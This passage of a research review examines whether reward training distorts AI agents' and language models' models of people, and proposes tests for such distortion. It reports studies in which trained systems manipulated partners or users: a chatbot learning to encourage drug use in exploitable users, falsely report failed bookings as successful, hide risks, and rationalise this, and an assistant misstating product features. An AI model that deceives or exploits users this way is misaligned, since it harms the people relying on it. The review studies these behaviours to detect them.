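No sensible agent would choose some of those sequences, so the researchers also used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent had followed at other times. Each model was most accurate about the policy the agent was following when the model was saved. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This limits how far planning can improve an agent, because a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will earn more reward. The effect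 was weaker on Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

### How the policy prior hides the errors

MuZero's search normally starts from the *policy prior*, the policy network's estimate of which moves are promising. Jinke He and colleagues replaced it with a prior that favoured no move over any other, and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model alone. Planning still worked to some extent on Cart Pole, but far less well than with a perfect model. It failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout.

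With the policy prior restored, planning with the learned model beat the prior alone on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with a perfect model did. On Breakout it brought no improvement. Results from Cart Pole early in training suggested that the prior helps so much because it keeps the search near actions the agent already favours, where the model's predictions were more accurate. An agent can therefore score well with a model that would mislead it almost anywhere else, and its score gives little sign of the problem.

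The experiment had no comparison group trained on a prediction loss, so it can't separate the effect of learning from reward from the effect of narrow data. Narrow data probably explain part of the error, because Lambert and colleagues' cartpole models had a similar weakness even though they were trained only to predict. Losses with a richer training signal might generalise better from little data, as He and colleagues suspect, but they did not test this.

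### If the environment were a person

None of the three tasks includes a person, so applying these results to people is an inference. If the pattern carried over, the model would most accurately predict people's responses to things the agent often says, and its predictions would be least constrained for things the agent never says.

Suppose the assistant in the running example flatters users in 99 conversations out of 100. If the model's errors are squared and averaged, predicting that honesty satisfies 10% of users when it really satisfies 60% adds about as much to the average as predicting that flattery satisfies 85% when it really satisfies 90%. A policy prior that favoured flattery would then keep the search away from honest answers, so the agent would rarely get evidence of the mistake.

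This error concerns the reward itself, so it isn't the kind that defines a model tuned for influence. If some answer the assistant never gives would please users even more than flattery, the same weakness could keep the assistant from finding it. The MuZero results suggest that a reward-trained model is reliable mainly for behavior close to what the agent usually does, which would make the agent worse at finding new ways to influence people.

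### Robots that learn a partner's strategy

Some roboticists have trained agents to model a partner in order to influence them. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) introduced one such method, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent). It extends a 2020 method called LILI, which assumes everyone adapts to the robot in the same way.

In this work, a *strategy* is how a person will behave during one round of an interaction, such as where they will hide in a game of tag. People may change strategy between rounds in response to the robot. The robot never observes the strategy, only its own positions, actions and rewards. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the record of a round, $\tau$, into ten numbers, $z$. A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ then takes $z$ and the robot's path, $\xi$, and tries to reconstruct the rewards $r$ that the robot received:

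$$L_z=\lVert r-\mathcal{D}(\xi,\mathcal{E}(\tau))\rVert$$

Another loss term trains the robot to anticipate changes in strategy. The network infers from the last four rounds how the person tends to adapt, and predicts the next $z$. The term compares the rewards that this $z$ implies with those the robot then receives. Reward alone trains the partner model, apart from a term that keeps the representation close to a standard distribution, so no part of the loss compares $z$ with what the person was actually doing.

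The reward determines how much room this leaves for error. In the game of tag, a player hides somewhere on a circle, and the robot's reward at each of ten time steps is minus its distance from the hiding place. If the robot moved straight down the middle of the circle, it would get the same rewards from a player on the left as from one at the matching point on the right. Almost any other path would give different rewards, so training on reward favors a model that represents where players hide, but not whether they enjoy the game.

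Twenty-two people played tag against a virtual robot, for a total of 15,000 rounds with RILI and 15,000 with LILI. The robot started with no experience and kept learning as one player replaced another. It caught a player if it finished within half the circle's radius of them, and it did this 37% more often with RILI than with LILI.

The robot also changed where people hid. It began each round in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when players hid there. Without its influence, they would hide there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, RILI's players hid there significantly more often than LILI's. The robot learned to herd people because training rewarded it over many rounds, not because Parekh and Losey had programmed it to.

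In a second study, a robot arm practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners, then tried to pick the same coloured block as a person. Eleven people each played 30 rounds with each method, and RILI matched the choices of ten of them more often than LILI did. LILI chose the middle of the five blocks 86.7% of the time, while the people playing with it chose that block only 33.6% of the time. Parekh and Losey attribute LILI's choices to caution, though they might look like the result of a false belief about people's preferences. The middle block is the closest on average to the person's choice, so it is a safe pick for a robot that can't predict that choice.

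Two of the participants cooperated by copying the robot's previous choice. With LILI, the robot kept choosing the middle block by default, so these participants settled on it too, which made the robot's choice correct. This is a small-scale example of Demski's worry about agents that make their own predictions come true.

Parekh and Losey scored the methods by catches, distances, matched blocks and players' hiding places. All of these measure reward or influence, so the studies do not show what $z$ represents about a person.

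### Influence that nobody demonstrated

RILI practised on its partners, but an agent can also learn to influence people from recordings of them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. They recorded pairs of people playing 20 games under the ordinary rules and five in which one player had an extra task that the other didn't know about. They then changed the rewards in these recordings to suit a new task and trained an agent on the edited recordings, with no further play.

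In one new task, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. No player in the recordings had passed a plate this way.

The agent had combined pieces of different recorded games. Some players put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others picked up a plate that happened to be close. When a nearby plate leads a partner to serve a soup, the Bellman update raises the value of having a plate near the partner, and then the value of putting one there. With ten human partners, these agents earned more reward than both agents that imitated the recordings and agents that had practised with a population of artificial partners in a simulator.

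This agent had no separate model of its partner. It had learned about people only through its estimates of the value of actions, such as leaving a plate within reach. It could make those estimates without representing why people change their plans or whether they notice that the agent has steered them, so it may have omitted those facts.

For two other kitchens, Hong and colleagues added an explicit representation of the partner's strategy. Unlike Parekh and Losey, they trained it to predict the next state of the game, without using reward. Tomato-only soups now earned double, and the agent learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes. It earned noticeably more than an agent that received the same history but had no prediction loss. Training a partner model on prediction can make an agent better at influencing people.

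To check that the human partners had changed their behaviour, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions. All the methods then earned about the same reward, which suggests that the extra reward came from influencing the human partners. But the researchers evaluated the agents by reward and examples of play, and did not measure how well the learned strategies matched what partners intended.

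### A robot with an explicit model of human goals

Keeping beliefs about people in a separate, labelled part of the agent makes such a measurement possible. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, gave a robot a list of 30 recipes and had it help a person cook one of them without being told which. For each recipe, the robot also had examples of how someone making it might act. After each human action $a$, it updates its belief $b(g)$ that the person's goal is recipe $g$:

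$$b_{\text{new}}(g)\propto \bar\pi_g(a\mid s,H)\,b_{\text{old}}(g)$$

Here $\bar\pi_g(a\mid s,H)$ is the probability that someone making recipe $g$ would take action $a$, given the state $s$ of the kitchen and the history $H$ of earlier actions. Parfait and oatmeal both need oats, so fetching oats does little to show which one the person is making. Fetching sugar suggests parfait, and fetching salt suggests oatmeal. The robot therefore plans to do jobs that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the person to take the step that reveals more about the recipe.

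This robot influences its partner to improve its own beliefs, and Ghose and colleagues scored those beliefs separately from the cooking. They trained a network on 300,000 generated action sequences to estimate the goal probabilities, and it identified the correct recipe for 83.86% of held-out sequences. In simulated cooking, the robot and its partner averaged 0.70 steps more than necessary on recipes that needed an average of 18.7 steps. A method that updated its beliefs in a similar way, but did not steer the partner towards actions that would reveal the goal, took 11.0 extra steps.

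The researchers also tested the two parts of the robot's planning objective separately. A robot that only favoured general-purpose actions predicted its partner's goal well but wasted steps. One that planned only around expected changes in its beliefs wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. The full method did better than either on both measures. In this simulation at least, an agent's efficiency did not reliably indicate how well it predicted its partner's goal.

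There is little evidence about real people. The simulated partners followed generated recipes, and in the two cooking trials with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the human. An explicit model can also be wrong, because the probabilities of its 30 recipes must sum to 1. If someone cooked a dish that was not on the list, the robot would still assign all the probability to dishes that were.

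### Partner models inside newer agents

Most agents have no labelled variable for a partner's goal or skill. Researchers test whether an agent represents these anyway by training *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a variable from the network's internal activations.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, applied probes to Overcooked agents trained on reward alone. The agents had a memory but no separate world model. Their artificial partners worked at different speeds on two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. Probes could not decode the partner's speeds from the agent's memory at the start of a game, but they became more accurate as the game went on, even though the agents had not met these partners in training.

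The agents also used what they learned when dividing the work, tending to give each partner the job that partner was faster at. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, the agents reassigned the work.

In another version, the agents met equally varied partners but could not choose the partners' jobs, and probes recovered much less about the partners' speeds. This is the most direct evidence so far that reward training leads an agent to represent what it needs to influence a partner, and to represent less when it cannot.

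One comparison complicates that reading. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could assign jobs but met only one partner, so they had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Probes still recovered more information about new partners' speeds from these agents' memories than from those of the agents without influence. Fast and slow partners leave a kitchen in different states, so some information about speed may enter an agent's memory whether or not it is useful. An agent that can switch its partner between jobs may also see more of what the partner can do.

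The probes also covered only abilities that affect how many soups the team delivers, so the experiment did not test for gaps or false beliefs about facts that don't affect reward.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested an agent with people and measured its predictions of them separately from reward. They trained it to earn reward and to predict the next state of the game, using many generated kitchens and artificial partners of different skill levels. Removing the prediction loss clearly lowered the reward it earned with unfamiliar artificial partners. In games with 73 human participants, the full agent earned more reward than agents trained with five other methods, and it predicted people's next movements (up, down, left, right or stay) more accurately than chance.

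A probe of one such agent's memory could also show whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. In games with people, the same probe's estimates loosely matched the experience participants reported. The agent appeared to act on this information too. In one kitchen, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a weaker partner it chose the pot that would get at least one soup cooking.

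The same kind of probe found no sign of partner skill in a comparison agent that had trained only with copies of itself. That agent lacked both the varied partners and the prediction loss, so the comparison doesn't show which one produced the representation. Zhang and colleagues also found that the representation captured a partner's general level of skill but not their detailed intentions.

Although the agent's training included a prediction loss, its predictions were less accurate for people who scored lower in the game. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, although good predictions may also have helped the team to score.

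## Does training on human approval distort what language models believe about people?

Developers often release both a base language model and the post-trained model they made from it, so researchers can ask both to predict what people did and see what the further training changed. This comparison is rarely possible with game-playing agents. The post-trained language models predicted less accurately in several of these tests, but the result depends on the behaviour and on how researchers ask for the prediction.

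### Predicting moves in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four families of games:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects each proposal.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy it.
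- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange prices. The person can accept, refuse or deal with somebody else.
- In the matrix games, the person plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The participants' opponents were language models or strategies derived from one. Participants in the first three families were not told this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible.

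For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject" as the next token. They correlated these probabilities with what people chose. The base model's probabilities had the stronger correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

| Game family | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
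|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| **Total** | **10,050** | **213** | **22** |

The 120 pairs and four families allowed 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a family if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won 380 of the 480 comparisons.

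Prompt format doesn't explain the gap. In the main test, base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat format they were trained on. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. Wording also made little difference across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, some of which included instructions to be selfish, fair or emotional. With explicit requests for a participant's decision, base models won 105 comparisons to 3, so the gap did not arise simply because post-trained models, without an instruction to predict a person, reported what they would do themselves.

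The base models were only moderately good at the task, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. Because the score is a correlation, a model that overestimated everyone's chance of accepting by 20 percentage points would score the same as one that got every chance right. These results therefore can't show whether post-training makes models too optimistic overall.

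### Where post-training improves predictions

The result reverses in simpler settings. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs on 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once, covering about 93,000 decisions. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14, and won the majority in each of the 12 types of game. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

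The same reversal occurs within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32. From the second round onward, base models won 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion followed the same pattern, though post-trained models led by less in the first round.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that post-training damages a model's abilities across the board, because such damage would also make the model do worse in the first round. Post-training also seems to matter more in larger models. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

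### A shift towards how people ought to behave

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a *normative* bias, a tendency to predict what people ought to do instead of what they do. Human raters approve of replies that are fair, cooperative and sensible. In a single game or a simple lottery, people often act roughly as theory recommends, so the bias makes predictions more accurate. Over many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which a model biased towards approved behaviour will fail to predict.

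Their direct evidence for the shift comes from the one-shot games. For each game they computed the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28.

However, "normative" here can mean either the game's equilibrium or what raters would call fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which raters are unlikely to call fair. Being close to equilibrium in one-shot games therefore doesn't show that post-trained models overpredict kindness in repeated ones. Shapira and colleagues report which model predicted the repeated games better, but not whether the errors leaned towards cooperation. Their explanation fits the pattern of wins and losses, but others might too. For example, one-shot games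 are common in textbooks, and post-training may strengthen a model's recall of textbook answers.

On either reading, the post-trained models' predictions about people are distorted. This is not evidence that the models are tuned for influence, because they got worse at predicting whether someone would accept an offer or buy a product, which is what a negotiator or seller most needs to know.

It also isn't strong evidence against tuning, because the models' training had rewarded replies that raters liked, not sales or good bargains. A proper test would compare each pair on how people rate different replies, and then on what those people understand and how they fare afterwards, none of which the games measured. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of approval, because most of the post-trained models had been trained on example answers as well as on preferences.

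### Psychology experiments and surveys

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a smaller effect across a much wider range of behaviour. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and calculated each model's prediction loss from the probability it gave to each response. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base versions in almost every direct comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

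The result for reasoning models suggests that human approval isn't the only cause. Developers train these models largely to reach correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. Reasoning was one of the two areas with the largest losses, and a model trained to avoid common mistakes might well stop predicting them. Models adapted to process images also did slightly worse. But Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, predicted new experiments better than its base model did. So whether further training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on what it is trained to do.

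The gap between base and instruction-trained models has widened over time. In the Qwen family, instruction training worsened predictions by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation and by 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving. Telling the models about a participant's age, nationality or diagnosis made almost no difference to how well they predicted that individual.

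The evidence from surveys is more mixed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking a model about public opinion. In *emulation*, the model answers many times as if it were a member of some group, such as Republicans, and the researchers count the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The researchers tested three pairs of models on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. The table gives the average error, which is the share of responses that would have to change to match the real survey.

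| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at answering as people would, but it made two of them better at stating what people think. Spreading the responses evenly over the options gives an error of 0.271, so by this measure even the base models were barely useful for emulating people. They did better on a measure that gives credit for answers close to the right one.

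The post-trained models' emulated answers had a *reduced spread*, and their wording varied much less from one answer to the next. But the differences between groups were about twice as large as in reality, as though every Republican held the typical Republican view. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found in *SimBench* that post-training can help. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, instruction-trained ones predicted the distribution of human answers better than base models did. On questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer, instruction training added up to 40 points on a scale where 0 is as good as predicting that every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect. The gain shrank steadily as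 disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions instruction training made predictions worse.

In this comparison, Hu and colleagues used the method that worked better for each kind of model. They read the base models' token probabilities but asked the instruction-trained models to state percentages, which were consistently more accurate for those models. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both, so their results may understate what post-trained models have learned about people, even though the version of the prompt that asked for a prediction made no difference.

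### Narrower outputs

Three things could explain why a post-trained model predicts people badly. Its outputs may have become less varied, it may still represent the right answer but no longer output it, or its representations of people may have changed.

There is a mathematical reason to expect narrower outputs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for training that maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its base version. If $y$ is a reply to a prompt $x$ and $r$ is its reward, the best policy is

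$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and raters score the first answer one point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the first answer's share rises to 80%, and at $\beta = 3$ it rises to 97%. A modest preference among raters can almost eliminate the other answer.

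The formula multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward, as VMBPO does to the transitions in a world model. It describes what the assistant writes in reply to a prompt it was trained on, and doesn't require the same shift when the model predicts somebody else's behaviour. If the model failed to keep the two tasks apart, it would expect people to give approved responses too often, which is optimistic bias. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

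Models become more certain during post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two series of models from their base versions through training on examples, then on preferences and, for one series, on checkable answers. First-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. Since Shapira and colleagues used this kind of probability, some of the loss they measured may come from overconfidence.

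The narrowing can also come from training data rather than reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced three versions of the Olmo 3 model and found that the sharpest loss of variety depended on the training data. When the example answers came from just two other models, most of the variety disappeared before any training on preferences. On some tasks, nearly all of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers, which would still make the model worse at predicting people who make mistakes. Narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce too much variety on some datasets.

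Narrowing alone cannot explain several results. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also predicted people's choices less accurately, whereas a model that only became more certain of its top answer would match those choices as often as before. In the bargaining games, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for the post-trained version, which tended to give higher chances of acceptance to offers that people rejected. Greater certainty can weaken a correlation, but it would not normally reverse one. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effects statistically and estimated that narrowing worsened instruction-trained models' results by 1.74 points, and that other effects of the training worsened them by a further 6.46.

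### Changed outputs or changed beliefs

The survey results fit the second explanation best. If a model's estimates of public opinion become more accurate after training, it has presumably not lost its information about what people think. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant. The model therefore gives an assistant's impression of a Republican when asked to answer as one, but when asked for percentages, it draws on what it has learned, as a good assistant would. They add that their data can't distinguish this account from a simple loss of variety.

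Training for user satisfaction can make a model say things it appears not to believe. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that recommended products and had information about them that shoppers couldn't see. When this information showed that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the assistant said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on satisfaction and 67.9% after. When the information didn't cover the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

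Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question about the same feature. They concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. This resembles an agent that uses an accurate world model to manipulate people, rather than one whose world model is tuned for influence. Evidence from models' internal activations is consistent with this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a direction separating true statements from false ones in a base model could switch a post-trained model's answers about as effectively as the post-trained model's own direction. But both studies concern facts about the world, and training might affect beliefs about people differently.

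An experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes closer to people's views. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, for example individual choice over loyalty to the group, using questions about everyday decisions. They then described one of the two values and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. This tests whether a model recognises a value, so a model could pass without acting on the value it had been trained against.

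The models increasingly failed at the task as training went on. Llama 3.1 started out good at it, but its score fell almost to zero. On most of the questions where it would no longer follow the opposing view, it also no longer recognised that view. At face value, the training had removed its understanding of people who disagree with the favoured side.

Two details suggest a shallower change than a loss of knowledge. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both values to the right answers, so a model that always picked the favoured answer would score zero, whatever it knew. After a small number of further training steps on recognition questions, the score on new questions rose above 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. This quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the network but the model had stopped using it to answer. Until someone retrains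 the model, whether the knowledge is lost or merely unused hardly matters to people who rely on its predictions.

A change in what the models output, with their knowledge largely intact, explains the survey results better than a change in their beliefs. The repeated games are the hardest results to explain this way, because the post-trained models failed there even when the prompt asked for a prediction. An obvious next test is to ask the models to state percentages for the same decisions. These comparisons also cover only models that anyone can download, because companies don't release the base versions of their leading models, so it is unknown whether the gap persists in the strongest models.

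### Learning which users can be exploited

None of these comparisons asks whether training makes a model better at influencing people. An older experiment does, although it doesn't measure beliefs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

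- In therapy conversations, users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use rewarded the chatbot for giving it. It learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users gave poor ratings if they were told about the error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
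- Users who asked political questions liked to hear their own views. The chatbot learned to agree with even extreme ones.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users exploitable, while the rest gave good ratings to good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. It gave different answers to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character traits.

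We would expect this from the theory of value equivalence. The two kinds of user reward different answers, so a model that confused them would get the value of its answers wrong. Training on approval therefore favors tracking whatever distinguishes them, even if the difference affects few conversations.

The chatbot could tell exploitable users from the others fairly easily because the prompt described each user, and the exploitable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the results held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could use other cues, but those cues were still in the prompt. A real user's vulnerability would usually be harder to infer. The experiment included no real users, and the researchers did not examine the chatbot's internal representations. Their results show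 that the chatbot was sensitive to features that predict reward, but not whether it also held false beliefs about the users it was harming or represented their interests at all.

### Reasoning that justifies rewarded actions

The chatbot's written reasoning gives limited evidence on this question. Williams and colleagues had a version trained with 10% exploitable users write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The chatbot almost always justified its harmful replies, usually by claiming they were good for the user, and it sometimes misread the user's description to reach that conclusion. Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours.

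Taken literally, this is close to a model of people tuned for influence. The chatbot's behaviour accurately tracked which people would reward encouragement, but its reasoning contained a false account of what would help them. The rewards gave no incentive to correct this error, because a reply earned the same rating whether or not it helped.

But written reasoning may not show what produced a reply. A model trained to give reassuring answers may write reassuring explanations too, without representing anything false about the user. In some of the reasoning, the chatbot also wrote that it should manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's own good, which doesn't suggest that it had mistaken manipulation for honest advice. Williams and colleagues read examples of the reasoning but didn't measure how often each kind occurred.

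The habit extends beyond beliefs about people. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded models for choices such as recommending a delayed payoff over an immediate one, then instructed them to do the reverse. The models' reasoning increasingly distorted the instructions to fit the choice that training had rewarded.

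## How can distortion be detected from predictions and choices?

Researchers can look for distortion by comparing a chatbot's predictions about users with what the users do. Its written reasoning may not show what it believes about them. If researchers can query an agent's world model, they can check what it predicts would follow an answer the agent would never give. Otherwise, they can study only the agent's choices. In both cases, an error suggests that reward is the cause only if a comparable model trained on prediction shows less of the same error.

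### Turning hidden states into responses

A model like MuZero's predicts hidden states, which have no agreed meaning, so engineers first have to train a *decoder*, a small network that translates hidden states into something observable, such as a user's score on a short quiz about the answer they received.

The decoder should be trained on hidden states that the agent computed from real conversations, each paired with that user's quiz score. If it were trained on the model's predicted states instead, it could learn to correct the model's mistakes, and the test would miss them. For example, suppose the model predicts a state that means "informed" for every flattered user. A decoder trained on those states and real quiz scores would learn to translate them as "misled". The conversations should also include both honest and flattering answers. Otherwise the decoder might learn that satisfied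 users are usually informed, and predict that flattered users are informed too, whatever the hidden state contains.

If the decoder can't beat guessing the average even on real conversations, the agent has probably omitted the fact. If it does well on real conversations but badly on predicted states, the model is probably predicting a false outcome, which is substitution. This reasoning assumes that both kinds of state encode information in the same way, which MuZero's loss doesn't require. Decoding satisfaction gives a rough check, because the model has to predict satisfaction well. If the decoder gets satisfaction wrong too, the error is more likely to come from the decoder than from the model's prediction.

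### Comparing predictions with people

To look for substitution, engineers can use test functions that played no part in training. For a test function $f$ and an action $a$, the model's error is

$$E_f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[f(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}_{T}[f(s')\mid s,a]$$

where $\hat T$ is the model and $T$ is the truth. For the false model of flattery from earlier, the error is 0 for "satisfied" and 0.9 for "informed".

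Quizzing users on what they understood is a useful test because it measures something other than satisfaction, and it doesn't require many people. If 10% of flattered users are actually informed, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect an error of 90 points. Small groups are harder to detect, because if 2% of users are especially vulnerable, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

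**Rarely used actions.** The usual average error weights each action by how often the agent takes it:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,|E_f(a)|$$

In an assistant that almost always flatters, this hides mistakes about honesty, so engineers should report $E_f(a)$ separately for each action. MuZero's errors on unfamiliar policies suggest that such mistakes would be common.

The human data is hard to get. If an assistant flatters 99 times out of 100, engineers would need about 10,000 ordinary conversations to observe 100 honest answers, and those answers might have gone to unusual users, such as people who asked for bluntness. If a coin toss decides whether each user gets a flattering or an honest answer, 200 conversations give about 100 of each, and the two groups of users are comparable. Nobody should run that experiment with seriously harmful answers, so some of a model's predictions will remain untested.

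**Variance.** Reduced spread shows up in the ratio

$$\rho_f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat T}[f(s')\mid s,a]}{\mathrm{Var}_{T}[f(s')\mid s,a]}$$

A ratio below 1 means the model predicts too little variety. For the person whose response is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, a model that always predicts 5 has a ratio of 0. The measure suits responses with several levels, such as ratings. For a yes-or-no response, the variance depends only on the average, so a low ratio may just mean the model has the average wrong.

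Two errors can also cancel and leave a ratio of 1. Suppose people's ratings have a variance of 20 within groups and 5 between groups, for a total of 25. A model that doubles the differences between groups raises the between-group variance to 20. If it also reduces the within-group variance to 5, the total is still 25. Post-trained language models made both kinds of error when they answered surveys as members of political groups, so engineers should calculate separate ratios for the variance within groups and between groups. To do this, engineers need many people's responses to the same action and a record of each person's group.

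**Optimism.** An optimistic model overpredicts a response by more when the response earns more. To measure this, engineers add up the probabilities of all responses with the same return $R$, and fit a line:

$$\log\frac{\hat p(R)}{p(R)}=\alpha+\beta\log R$$

Here $\hat p$ and $p$ are the predicted and observed frequencies. The slope $\beta$ is 0 for an accurate model and 1 for the return-weighted model from *Mismatched No More*.

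The false model of flattery has a slope of 0 because it moves probability only between outcomes with the same return. This test would therefore miss the distortion, although the quiz would detect it.

Engineers should run the optimism test on actions chosen at random, because a planner tends to choose actions that the model overestimates, even when the model's errors are random. The test also needs enough data to count rare responses. If a model predicts a response that nobody in the sample gave, the ratio is infinite, and only a larger sample can show whether people give that response rarely or never.

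### Why matching behaviour isn't enough

Collecting quiz scores is expensive, so it's tempting to judge a world model by whether it leads an agent to act as it would in reality. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, use this idea to train *text world models*, language models that simulate a website or game by writing what the agent would see next. Ideally, an agent would give every action the same probability after the predicted text as after the real text. They approximate this with a score based on a single action:

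$$R_{\text{beh}}=-\big|\bar\ell(a^*\mid h,\hat s)-\bar\ell(a^*\mid h,s)\big|$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\hat s$ is the predicted text, $s$ is the real text and $a^*$ is the action recorded next in the data. The term $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference agent gives to that action. A perfect score is 0.

The behaviour score detects errors that other measures miss. Huang and colleagues edited pages from a simulated shop, removing either the product the agent needed or some irrelevant products. The page without the needed product scored 0.96 on a measure of word overlap, while the page without the irrelevant products scored 0.80. Their behaviour scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 0.10 and 0.76.

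Training the simulator on the behaviour score also reduced one kind of optimistic error. In a text adventure, the weakest agent failed every real game but succeeded in 42.5% of simulated games before this training and 9.5% after it.

But an error affects the score only if it changes what the agent does. In one game, the agent had to fetch a lettuce from a fridge. The real fridge also held half a bag of chips, while the simulated one held a bell pepper. The agent took the lettuce either way, so the mistake didn't affect the score.

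That hardly matters for a fridge, but the same thing could happen with a user's understanding. Suppose a model predicts that a flattered user is informed when the user is actually misled, and the recorded next action is to ask whether they need anything else. If the reference agent is equally likely to ask this whether the user is informed or misled, the model gets a perfect score, and it could do so even if it were wrong about every user's understanding.

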